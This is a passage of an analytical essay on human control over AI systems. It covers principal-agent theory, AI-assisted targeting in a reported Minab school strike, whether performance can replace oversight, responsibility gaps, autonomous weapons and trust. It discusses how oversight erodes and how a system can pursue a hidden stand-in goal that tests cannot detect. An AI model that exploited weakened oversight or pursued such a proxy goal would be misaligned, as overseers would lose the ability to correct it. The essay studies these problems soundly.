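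The model also shows why a manager might drift into this position. Being informed is worth B(1 − ea) to her, the difference between her own choice and what she would otherwise get from the system. This is 14.5 points with the first system and 10.9 with the better one. If a were only 0.5, it would be 52.5 with the first system. So the better the system and the closer its aims are to hers, the less reason she has to look for herself. Aghion and Tirole treat E and e as choices, and their principal responds to a good agent by informing herself less, so good performance weakens control as well as being poor evidence that control is strong.

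The danger is that the system's plans can start to suit the person who approves them less well without her noticing. This could happen if the hospital starts to care more about night-shift fatigue and nobody tells the system, because its plans would still look much the same. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the system's information may be "soft", meaning she can't verify it and has to treat a proposal as a mere suggestion. She approves the plan without knowing whether she would have chosen it.

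Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency also shift real authority to the agent. They mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they did nothing until it arrived. But if one of the possible projects would do harm, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her evidence that rules that project out. This works only with "hard" information, which she can check. The manager might insist on seeing the rota for every nurse who has worked more than 60 hours, even if she can't work out a better plan herself.

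### Where AI agents differ from human ones

The agent in these models wants something for himself, such as an easier job or a better career, but a staffing system has no career to advance. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that the theory still applies because biased training data or a badly defined objective can make a system's output differ from what its principal wants. This seems right as far as the formula goes, since *a* can be below 1 whether the cause is selfishness or a poor specification. If the cause is faulty data, trying to change the system's motives would be the wrong remedy.

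Aghion and Tirole's principal has a good reason to hold back. If she often overrules the agent, he makes less effort to find good projects, so e falls as E rises. Human oversight of a staffing system doesn't have this drawback, because the system doesn't search less thoroughly after the manager rejects a plan. With e fixed at 0.99 and a at 0.9, raising E from 0.05 to 0.2 increases the payoff from 89.6 to 91.3. The only remaining reason not to check more is the time it takes the manager, although developers who train a system on people's approvals could recreate the original problem in another form.

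AI systems are also harder to oversee than employees because pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal have little effect on software. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Delegation to AI may also be harder to reverse. Wuttke and colleagues warn that a tax office that lets its experienced assessors go can end up unable to take the work back, even when the system performs badly.

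Employers can normally change what they ask of an employee, but an organisation that rents a commercial model is bound by limits set in the vendor's training, which it can neither inspect nor renegotiate. Park calls this *stacked delegation*. He gave models 20 decisions between two options and varied the context to see whether they would change their recommendation. Llama was much less likely to change its recommendation after the alignment training that developers use to instil values such as safety and honesty. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid as Llama was after this training, or more so.

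Park also calculates how far a model must depart from its usual pattern of answers before it stops favouring its original option. On his scale, the minimum departure is about 0.5 if the model normally chooses that option 90% of the time, and about 2.8 if it does so 99.9% of the time. Users may therefore find it very hard to change the choices of a very consistent model. This resistance is often desirable, as when the option the model refuses would endanger people, and Park accepts that it prevents harmful recommendations. It becomes a problem of control when the customer has a legitimate reason to choose differently.

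### Whether people feel in control

Wuttke and colleagues tested how the public reacts to delegation of this kind. They asked 1,198 people in the United Kingdom to read descriptions of government work on taxes, welfare benefits and risk assessments for bail. Some descriptions had officials doing the work, and others had AI doing it with tangible benefits. A third group kept the benefits but added a paragraph about a drawback: the government might become dependent on the AI, people might be unable to challenge its decisions fully, or its workings were opaque.

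The versions that mentioned only benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also increased people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. When the text mentioned a drawback, that sense rose much more, from 4.14 in the human version to about 5.4, and trust fell below the human version's level. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

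The rise in trust is hard to interpret because people may have been responding to the promised benefits rather than to AI. More strikingly, people who had just read good news about a service still felt less in control. But the questions concerned the whole country, for example whether "we are losing control over the important decisions of government", so they didn't establish whether a claimant could get a decision changed. A claimant may have no more power to correct a wrong refusal by an official than one by a machine. The experiment shows that the public doesn't equate good service with control, but not whether AI takes control away from anyone.

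Wuttke and colleagues suspect a pattern they call "failure by success", in which early gains encourage wider use until people notice what they have given up. Because they asked their questions in a single session, they couldn't observe this. Their evidence is that people dislike the drawbacks once someone points them out.

### Whether human judgement is indispensable

Li and colleagues argue that human judgement is a structural requirement of any autonomous AI system that serves human purposes. They use the term *anchor* for a point where outside information, or a standard that people have authorised, enters the system. They want designers to work out what information a check requires and whether the system's own record can supply it before deciding who checks, how often, and who may change the goal.

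Li and colleagues' argument about identical records shows why some anchors are necessary. Another result is that no algorithm can determine, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goals for ever. For any computer program, one can imagine a system that runs the program and switches to a different goal if the program ever stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether such systems would keep their goals could also tell whether any program will stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in the 1930s. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may still be able to verify a particular system, or to give good odds that it will keep its goals for the next month.

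Designers can also calculate how far apart checks can be. If each step of a task has probability at least p of being correct when all earlier steps were correct, then the probability that L steps in a row are all correct is at least p^L. To keep that probability at 50% or more, designers can allow up to 13 steps between checks when p is 0.95, and up to 692 when p is 0.999. People therefore check a better system less often, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

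None of this requires a human. Software can check a database to see whether a court judgment exists, and Li and colleagues accept automating routine checks once people have validated them. They argue that people are needed because only a person or institution with the right standing can set or revise the goal. That is hard to deny, but it largely follows from their decision to consider only systems that serve human purposes and to define the principal as whoever is authorised to establish the goal. They also leave open whether the principal's standard is legitimate, which they think society has to judge.

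The argument supports human authority more directly than human judgement. A minister could sign a new goal for the tax office's system without reading it, and the goal would still be properly authorised. Li and colleagues recognise this problem and say that whoever signs must have the evidence, time and power to act. This is a good requirement, but it doesn't follow from any of their formal results.

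Li and colleagues' division between setting a goal and applying it works better for some tasks than for others. A railway can decide that trains should run within five minutes of the timetable and leave the rest to software. A hospital can tell its system to discharge patients who are "well enough", but much of the work is deciding what that means for a woman with two flights of stairs at home and nobody to help her. If the system decides such cases by itself, it gradually determines what the hospital's goal is. So when a task needs judgement, people who want to keep authority over the goal need to see at least some of the cases. Li and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, though their argument seems to lead to it.

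### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Press reports put the number of children killed at 120 or slightly more. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

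*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds, with the help of the Maven Smart System used by American forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Maven as the Pentagon's flagship AI-enabled software platform. Its main industry partner is the data company Palantir. The rate of strikes suggests the kind of overload that Aghion and Tirole had in mind, although it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, because many people shared the work.

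Most accounts agree that the information about the site was out of date. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the site had changed but the military's record of it had not. An analyst had noticed changes there years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, identifies two central failures: the targeting process missed the analyst's note, and computer systems that should have shared information didn't.

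Accounts differ over how much to blame AI. The Pentagon has not released its review, but IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says the review lists reliance on Palantir's system, old intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm among the causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). In March, the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

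These statements could all be true. Software that correctly retrieves an old record has done its job, and O'Connor's sources, former officials, say the AI systems largely performed as programmed. Petraeus's remark concerns formal authority, but real authority depends on what the person who approved the strike knew. Semafor reports that public sources showed a school there and that satellite images revealed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the old information and didn't compare recent images with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt the site was military. As with the invented reference, they could have found the error only by checking something outside the record.

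The case illustrates that a person can make the final decision without the one fact that mattered, even though a colleague had once written it down. It doesn't show that AI caused the deaths, or that a slower process with more people would have prevented them. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States blamed on outdated maps and databases. The failure was also one of performance, not only of control. A better system might have compared the satellite images by itself and flagged the new walls, and The Decoder notes that AI is supposed to close such gaps.

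It also raises a question of purpose that better targeting data would not have answered. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, says commanders used these systems mainly to generate as many valuable military targets as possible. The systems didn't address whether more strikes would bring victory, which is a matter of judgement. By late November the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings, which might show what the person who approved the strike on the school had on screen and how long they had to look at it.

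## Whether good performance is enough

Better software might have noticed the new walls around the school in Minab. If it had, the children might have lived, whether or not anyone had meaningful control over the strike. It is tempting to conclude that people should worry less about control and more about making systems work well. The argument for this view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People want control over AI systems because they want to prevent harm.
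2. In the conditions for which engineers have tested it, a good enough system does less harm by itself than it does with a person supervising it.
3. So in those conditions, a reliable system gives people all the control worth having.

### When supervision makes things worse

The second premise is plausible because supervisors can add errors as well as catch them. Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 1% of them wrong. Its supervisor catches half of these 100 errors, but she also overrules 2% of the correct decisions, which adds 198 new errors. The total rises from 100 to 248. To reduce the total, she would have to overrule fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions. If the system made a tenth as many errors and she still caught half, the limit would be about one in 2,000.

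These figures are invented, and how well people supervise machines is a separate question. But as Davidovic (2022) insists in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the answer is a matter of fact. She writes that if a ship's defences work better without a human in the loop, it will be very hard to justify keeping one there for safety.

Close supervision may also be impossible where automation is most useful. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, by Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, gives the example of underwater vehicles. Sea water absorbs radio waves, and messages sent by sound arrive late, so an operator on shore can't follow each decision. Albrecht and colleagues think that adding close human control to a highly autonomous system either limits its performance or leaves the human approving decisions they can't assess. If engineers could clearly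 demonstrate that a driverless car was safe enough, Albrecht and colleagues would find it difficult to say what ethical barrier remained.

The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. The calculation gives every error the same weight. If each of the 50 errors the supervisor catches would have killed a patient, and each of the 198 she adds keeps someone in hospital for an extra day, she is well worth having. The calculation also covers only control over individual decisions. A hospital that lets a system decide every case can still choose which wards use it, what it aims for and when to switch it off, and the calculation gives no reason to give up those choices.

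### Relying on results nobody can follow

Some people resist the argument because they think nobody should rely on a system whose workings they can't follow. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reject this view for computer simulations, which often involve far more steps than a scientist could check. They adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, whose good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely than a lucky cup from an unreliable machine would.

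On this view, scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's result without following the calculation, but they need grounds for thinking the simulation reliable. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such grounds: tests of the program against its mathematical model and against the world, agreement between quite different models, the successes and failures of earlier simulations, and expert knowledge. As an example of the second, epidemiologists compared a model that simulated individual Italians with one that divided the population into the cells of a grid. When such different models agree, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of either. Durán and Formanek also expect scientists to have reasons for trusting each of these sources, and admit that they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

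*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) makes a similar case for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they could see that it worked. When knowledge of causes is this incomplete, London argues, verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Some writers go further and call a preference for explainable systems a "lethal prejudice" if it reduces accuracy. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends the preference, partly because clinicians may share it.

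Clinicians' preferences affect performance too, because an accurate diagnosis doesn't help the patient if the doctor ignores it. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time by themselves. If they follow an opaque system in half of cases, and it is right 95% of the time, their patients get the right diagnosis 87.5% of the time. A clearer system that is right 92% of the time, and that doctors follow in 90% of cases, raises this to 90.8%.

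Reliabilists don't equate reliability with a high score. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their ID photographs. They used more than 1,850 photographs, and the network scored about 95% on a standard measure of how well it separated the two groups. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real pattern in the original pictures.

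Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well, although it was wrong about how they move. Durán holds that an algorithm's reliability depends on sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other researchers, as well as on its technical performance. Durán denies that anyone is justified in believing a man is a criminal because of his face.

Reliabilism therefore supports the argument from performance less than one might expect. Wu and Zhang's network did well on its tests, but they misinterpreted what the tests showed. Recognizing the mistake required some knowledge of crime and science.

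Reliabilism is also a theory about belief, while control concerns what people do. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medical AI but accept that a justified belief in a system's output isn't enough to justify acting on it. In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) stress the same point. For example, a surgeon may be justified in believing that an operation would lengthen a patient's life but still need the patient's consent.

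### Deferring by default

A doctor who disagrees with a reliable AI system must still decide whether to follow it. One option is AI preemptionism, Lange's (2025) term in *Epistemic Deference to AI* for the view that the system's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for it relies on track records. Suppose the system is right about a yes-or-no diagnosis in 95% of cases and the doctor in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, they will disagree in about 23, and the system will be right in about 19 of those. If the doctor can't tell which disagreements she is right about, she does best by deferring to the system every time.

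Lange thinks this goes too far. Experts can overlook things that a layperson knows, and a system's good record may lead users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. An AI also shows none of the hesitation or self-doubt that can reveal when a human expert has reached the limits of their knowledge. Lange would therefore have users defer by default, except when the question falls outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something the system plausibly didn't consider.

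A doctor who has just heard that her patient's daughter is going on holiday is in the last of these situations. The system's advantage of 19 to four is an average over all their disagreements, few of which involved news of this kind.

Lange presents this as an argument for human control that doesn't depend on moral or political values. The argument is that someone has to notice when there is a reason to hold back. It is a good argument, but it depends on what systems can't yet do. Developers could give the system access to the family's plans, or have a second system watch for unfamiliar cases. If these measures caught reasons to hold back better than the doctor does, Lange's reasoning would favour them, so someone who thinks good performance is enough can accept all of that reasoning.

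### How much risk is acceptable

The argument from performance doesn't specify how good a system has to be. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) answers that autonomous machines should be built to have a morally acceptable level of risk. A machine that falls short has a *control gap*. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) defines the term more exactly. A machine has a control gap when its actual causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Machines may lack this ability, but engineers can design them to behave as if they had it.

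Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare two drivers who each have an accident. The first was drunk, and he had a control gap from the moment he set off because he was exposing other people to too much risk. He would have had it even if he had got home safely. The second was sober but had the sun in her eyes, and she had no control gap, however terrible the result. A machine can make fewer mistakes than people do and still have a control gap, because we may forgive flaws that are part of being human but not comparable flaws in a machine if its makers could have avoided them.

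They describe four ways to close a gap. Developers can try to make the machine a real moral agent, give its operators meaningful human control, or surround it with safety barriers. Regulators can also restrict where it operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. A well-engineered machine in a suitable place may therefore not need meaningful human control. This is probably the most careful version of the view that performance is enough, because its standard is moral and not just the manufacturer's specification.

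Somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give designers, manufacturers and regulators a duty to ensure there are no control gaps.

However, treating moral control as a matter of risk may leave something out. A bank's software might reject applicants with foreign-sounding surnames in a town where all of them can get the same loan next door. The software would do them little material harm, but it would plainly be responding to the wrong reasons. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could count the insult of such a rejection among the risks. Acceptable risk would then cover everything that matters morally, including anything wrong with being judged by a machine, but nobody could work out a machine's control gap from its failure rate.

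### What control is for

Whether good performance is enough depends on why people want control. Davidovic mentions safety, the ability to assign responsibility, and dignity, and argues that human judgement can take different forms depending on the aim. Another purpose is legitimate authority. People may want a decision to come from someone entitled to make it, and may want a chance to challenge it.

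The ICRC separates its concerns about autonomous weapons in a similar way. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* treats unpredictable consequences as a risk to civilians, but bases the need for human agency on moral responsibility and dignity. The ICRC therefore recommends two bans, one on unpredictable autonomous weapons and another on those that target people. The second ban would be unnecessary if predictability were all that mattered. The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the ICRC repeated its call for both bans in August 2026.

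If safety is the only purpose of human control, the argument from performance is strong. One of Davidovic's examples shows how far safety and control can diverge. Engineers test a weapon together with its operators, and when the two perform badly together, they often change what the operators see. Davidovic imagines a system that recognises legitimate targets better than people do, but its testers distrust it whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. When the developers remove the misleading information from the screen, the testers rightly rely on the system more often.

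The change makes the weapon more accurate, so anyone who cares only about safety should welcome it. But the operators now agree with the machine because its developers removed what used to make them doubt it. If the object had been a real school bus, the operators could not have told from the new screen.

### A system that never errs

To separate the other purposes from safety, suppose a court uses an AI system to decide who stays in custody before trial, and the system never errs by the agreed standard. It detains everyone who would commit a crime if released and releases everyone else, though nobody could verify this in practice.

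An error-free system would spare a court some decisions, such as how to weigh wrongful detentions against wrongful releases. Suppose two imperfect systems each decide 10,000 cases and make 400 mistakes. One wrongly detains 300 people and wrongly releases 100, and the other does the reverse. They are equally accurate, so a court choosing between them has to decide how many harmless people it is willing to lock up to prevent a crime.

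Even when an AI system used in detention decisions performs well, someone still has to decide what counts as an error. This includes deciding whether shoplifting is serious enough to justify detention, and whether it matters that the defendant is the only parent of a small child. Measuring the system's accuracy can't settle these questions, because accuracy is measured against the answers to them. If parliament later abolishes an offence, the system may keep applying the old standard perfectly until someone changes it.

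It also matters who chose the standard. Even if the company that built the system chose the standard wisely, defendants could object that nobody gave the company the right to decide who goes to prison.

On one well-known theory, though, good performance can create authority. Joseph Raz, whose work Lange cites for the track-record argument, held that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following it than by relying on their own judgment. By that test, the error-free system might well have authority over the court. But Raz added that deciding correctly must matter more than deciding for oneself, which is usually true of the dose of a medicine but not of the choice of a husband or wife. A community may feel that it should decide for itself how to treat people it has not convicted, although a defendant who would be wrongly jailed for six months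 could reasonably disagree.

Defendants may also want a hearing. A hearing couldn't improve the decisions of a system that never errs, so if hearings exist only to get the right result, this court can abolish them. Many people would still think that the defendants had lost something, because a hearing obliges an official to listen to them and give them reasons. That objection isn't about accuracy, though the thought experiment doesn't prove that it is right.

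### Who answers for the decision

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap into the debate about machines in 2004. He argued that the makers and users of a machine that learns can't always predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame them for everything it does. He still thought society couldn't do without such machines.

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons because there might be nobody to hold responsible if one committed an atrocity. Its programmers might not have been able to foresee the atrocity, its commander might not have been able to prevent it, and punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow pointed out that a human who did the same thing would immediately face a war crimes charge. Some people would hold commanders responsible, but *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) notes that other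 cases involve nobody with a comparable role, such as when a self-driving car makes an error its developers couldn't reasonably have predicted.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that responsibility gaps exist. They think it is incoherent to call blame fitting when no human being can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, but nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.

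Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people think they see responsibility gaps. Some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. In other cases someone is to blame, but for an earlier choice that people overlook. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he crashes, but he could have left the car at home. Engineers may likewise be to blame for something they neglected long before their machine hurt anyone. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also think Sparrow's comparison with a human soldier is misleading. They think a machine that can't grasp moral reasons is more like a young child, and when a toddler breaks a window, nobody thinks there is blame that someone should bear but no one does.

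The formal argument is valid, but it depends on defining a gap in terms of fitting blame. Sparrow could restate his worry without that idea by saying that armies should not kill people by means that leave no one answerable. The comparison with a child also helps him somewhat, because nobody would give a toddler a gun, even if it rarely went off. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would agree, and would blame whoever handed it over. They therefore disagree with Sparrow mostly about whether people can make autonomous weapons safe enough to use.

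Albrecht and colleagues think only close human control over individual decisions can eliminate responsibility gaps. They conclude that if armies must avoid such gaps, fully autonomous weapons are unjustifiable, however safe they are. Their conclusion seems too strong if engineers and regulators can also be blamed.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, has since proposed replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones. In an *epistemic responsibility gap*, someone may well be to blame, but it is hard to identify who. In a *control misalignment*, the wrong people have control, or have too little of it. In the Minab case, for instance, there would be an epistemic gap if investigators could not establish who should have passed on the analyst's note, and a control misalignment if the people who approved targets had no way to check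 the military's records. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, likewise trace the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to advanced technology.

Good performance makes harm rarer, so there is less to answer for, but the harms that remain tend to be ones that nobody expected, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for them. If a car often fails in fog, a company that sends it out in fog is plainly to blame when it crashes. Once engineers have fixed every fault they can find, the next crash will probably have a cause that no one thought of, and everyone involved will have a good excuse.

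Predictability helps establish responsibility more than reliability does. The more precisely a company can foresee when its car will fail, the harder it is for the company to claim it didn't know. But a forecast doesn't determine who has to act on it, so people have to decide that before the car is on the road.

The error-free court system makes no mistaken decisions to blame anyone for. But a defendant who stays in custody can still ask who will defend the decision. Citing the system's accuracy doesn't answer the question, because accuracy only shows that the system applied the standard.

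### Being killed by a machine

The dignity objection to autonomous weapons depends less than any other on how well they work. The objection is that killing is so serious that the decision must belong to a person, who understands what death is and is capable of mercy. On this view, a weapon that fires when sensor readings match a profile treats a human being as an object to process.

Supporters of this objection often value it because engineers can't answer it. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), describes a "Principle of Human Control" that its author proposed for the day when machines might plausibly seem capable and trustworthy enough to make lethal decisions. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First*, criticise campaigners who rely mainly on the danger to civilians. They say this argument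 suggests that attacking soldiers with autonomous weapons is acceptable as long as civilians are safe, and that it is more open to "technological fixes".

On 3 December, less than two weeks after the Geneva conference ended, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) called for states to revisit a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people, arguing that machines should not decide who lives or dies. In August, Owuamanam (2026) had argued on the same blog, in *The machines must not choose who dies*, that autonomous systems must never choose and attack people unless humans have meaningful control over them. Owuamanam, a Jesuit who works in humanitarian aid, also warned that automated force would do the most harm to the people least able to build or resist it. Because this concern is about outcomes, it would remain even if the objection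 from dignity failed.

Such weapons have already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years ago, probably the first deaths of this kind. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If he was right, the outcome was highly predictable. But "everything" could include a soldier who had just dropped his rifle, and the ICRC (2026) warns that a person's status and protection can change rapidly before a strike.

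The usual reply to the dignity argument is that victims care more about whether they die than about who or what decided it. Suppose an army attacking a town of 1,000 civilians expects to kill ten of them with ordinary weapons, or two with an autonomous weapon. Civilians who had to choose beforehand would surely prefer the autonomous weapon, because it lowers their risk of being killed from one in 100 to one in 500.

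Davidovic applies similar reasoning to soldiers. An operator might target one man because he is in enemy uniform and carrying a rocket launcher towards a friendly base, or might set a weapon to attack anyone in a marked area who fits that description. If the information is equally good, Davidovic sees no moral difference between the two methods apart from which works better.

The reply is strong for the civilians but weaker for the soldiers the weapon is meant to attack, because a more reliable weapon is more likely to kill them. They would benefit only if the weapon were also better at recognising when to hold fire, for example if it never failed to recognise a surrender, as a frightened conscript might.

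Defenders of dignity also have trouble explaining why autonomous weapons are worse than some older ones. An artillery crew that shells a map reference ten kilometres away doesn't see the people it kills or consider them individually. If that is compatible with their dignity, it is hard to see why a machine that checks each target violates it. An officer chooses the place and time both when ordering the shelling and when launching a swarm of these machines, so that choice doesn't explain the difference.

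The most promising difference is that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, sorts individuals into those it will kill and those it will spare. People may reasonably object to having a machine make that judgment, but the objection looks weak beside the eight civilians who would survive in the town. It is stronger in court, where a judge usually has time to listen and nobody dies because of the delay.

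The argument from dignity applies only to some uses of autonomous weapons. It doesn't apply, for example, when an air-defence battery shoots down an unmanned missile. The ICRC suggested in 2018 that ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons directed at people but only limit those directed at objects, depending on the danger to human life.

### Where performance is enough

Lifts once had attendants who worked the controls and opened the doors. Automatic lifts replaced them, and passengers today don't feel that they have lost control of anything important. Safety was nearly all that passengers wanted, everyone agrees on what a lift is for, and running one doesn't involve judging the people inside. When all three conditions hold, nobody needs to supervise each decision of a system that performs well.

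Driverless cars come fairly close to a case where good performance is enough. But relying on their performance assumes that the tests were extensive enough to reveal rare disasters, that the roads still resemble the ones in the tests, and that the failure rate counts the harms that matter. These assumptions can become false without any change to the car. So even if good performance makes a supervisor unnecessary, human control is still needed, because someone has to keep checking the assumptions and be able to take the cars off the road.

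The court is different, because people want more from it than safety. Even if a system made better decisions than any judge, people with the right to choose its standard would still have to choose it, and people would still have to explain its decisions to the defendants. Its accuracy would be a good reason to consult it, and perhaps to follow it nearly always.

The air-defence battery that meets every performance requirement is more like the lift, as long as it fires only at unmanned missiles. Requiring an officer to approve each shot would probably make it less safe. Human control adds an officer who decides that the battery should be on at this place and time, knows what else is in the sky, and will have to answer for it if the battery hits an airliner.

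## Knowing what a system will do and knowing why

The officer in charge of an air-defence battery can rely on its record as long as it meets only the kinds of target its makers tested it against. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) argue that soldiers using weapons that adapt to new situations also need to understand why the weapons act as they do, and that armies currently give them no way to find out.

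### Thin and thick trust

In the slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks distinguish "thin" trust, which depends only on how predictable or reliable something is, from the "thick" trust that soldiers need in one another. Thin trust suits tools. A soldier trusts her rifle because it fires when she pulls the trigger, and she has no reason to ask what it values. Soldiers don't always know what a comrade will do, because battles change quickly and training can't include every situation. But if they know that he never leaves wounded people behind, they can work out roughly how he will act when the bridge they meant to cross is gone.

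The weapons Roff and Danks have in mind can recognise changes in their surroundings and plan beyond the immediate task, so they can do new things even in familiar places. Roff and Danks conclude that the weapons won't be predictable enough for thin trust in the confusion of war, and that soldiers would instead have to understand the weapons' values, beliefs and dispositions. But the weapons don't have human beliefs or desires, and soldiers learn little about what they have instead from how armies now buy weapons and train people to use them. The slides call the result a paradox because soldiers have less reason to trust more autonomous weapons.

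In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of someone who tells a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will move through the room or whom it will count as hostile. Danks says it is very hard to know whether a system will do the right thing in a surprising situation unless one understands what it prioritises.

It is a little hasty to infer that a robot is unpredictable because it is adaptable. As with the chess engine, soldiers may be able to foresee the result without foreseeing the moves. They may not care which way the robot turns at the door, but they do care whether it will shoot a medic. If it has encountered many medics in testing, its record may be enough to predict that. The argument for unpredictability is strongest for people unlike anyone in the tests, such as a prisoner whom the enemy has forced into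 a uniform.

The slides suggest that armies could give each weapon a specialist handler, as they do with dogs. Armies could also train the weapon with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions, and develop and buy weapons in a way that lets everyone involved understand them. Roff and Danks think all of these measures may be necessary.

A training card for British defence teams, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, attributes a different list to them: better training for operators, transparent design and continuous evaluation. It links each item to the Ministry of Defence's 2024 guidance on dependable AI. A ministry can more easily put these into a rulebook, but continuous evaluation mostly helps people learn more about what a system does. A dog's handler spends months with one animal and learns how it reacts when frightened or tired. The handler of an AI system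 might learn as much, but the developer could then install an update that changes how the system behaves.

### What trust between people rests on

Psychologists had drawn a similar distinction in how people trust each other. In *Trust in Close Relationships* (1985), John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna divided a person's trust in their partner into predictability, dependability and faith. Predictability comes from consistent behaviour, as when a husband always phones if he is going to be late. Dependability is confidence in his character, which grows when he could have let his wife down and didn't. (Engineers use the word differently.) Faith extends to situations that past experience doesn't cover. A wife who has never been seriously ill may still be sure that her husband would look after her if she were.

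John Lee and Katrina See adapted this scheme for machines in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They distinguish trust based on performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). For a system that advises on hospital discharges, performance is how often its advice is right. Process includes whether it takes account of the stairs to a patient's flat, and purpose is the job its designers meant it to do.

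Knowing a system's process and purpose can help in situations its track record doesn't cover. A driver who learns that her cruise control only measures the distance to the car ahead can work out that it won't stop at a red light, without having to try it. However, Lee and See use "purpose" to mean the designers' intentions. The designers of a simple machine like this one know what they have built, but developers who train a system on examples may get something other than what they intended.

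### Two systems with equal records

Suppose a health service tests two discharge systems on an island with a single hospital. System A recommends sending patients home if they are unlikely to get worse, and System B if they are unlikely to come back to the hospital. Islanders who get worse always come back because they have nowhere else to go, so the two systems make the same recommendation in all 10,000 test cases. By the rule of three, the health service can be 95% confident that the systems would differ on no more than three in 10,000 similar patients.

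The service then installs both systems in a city with four hospitals. A man whose wound may be infected plans to stay with his son across town when he leaves hospital. System A advises keeping him in hospital, while System B advises discharging him because he will go to a different hospital if the infection spreads. A hospital using B may report fewer readmissions than one using A, so managers who judge the systems by that figure would prefer B even though it harms more patients.

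More testing on the island would not have revealed the difference. If the health service started out thinking a system was equally likely to pursue the real purpose or the stand-in, it should still think so after 10,000 cases, because both possibilities predicted every result equally well. It would learn much more from a patient who was about to leave the island. Suppose a system like A would keep such a patient in hospital 90% of the time, and a system like B only 10%. If the system being tested advises keeping the patient in, the odds that it pursues the real purpose rise from 1:1 to 9:1. The same result with a second such patient raises them to 81:1.

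This works only if someone has thought of the stand-in. A tester who has ruled out readmissions could still miss that the system agrees with whichever consultant is on duty. Knowing how developers trained the system helps, since a tester who learns that they used readmission records will know which patients to try. For this purpose, the best of Roff and Danks's remedies may be a purchasing process that makes such information available.

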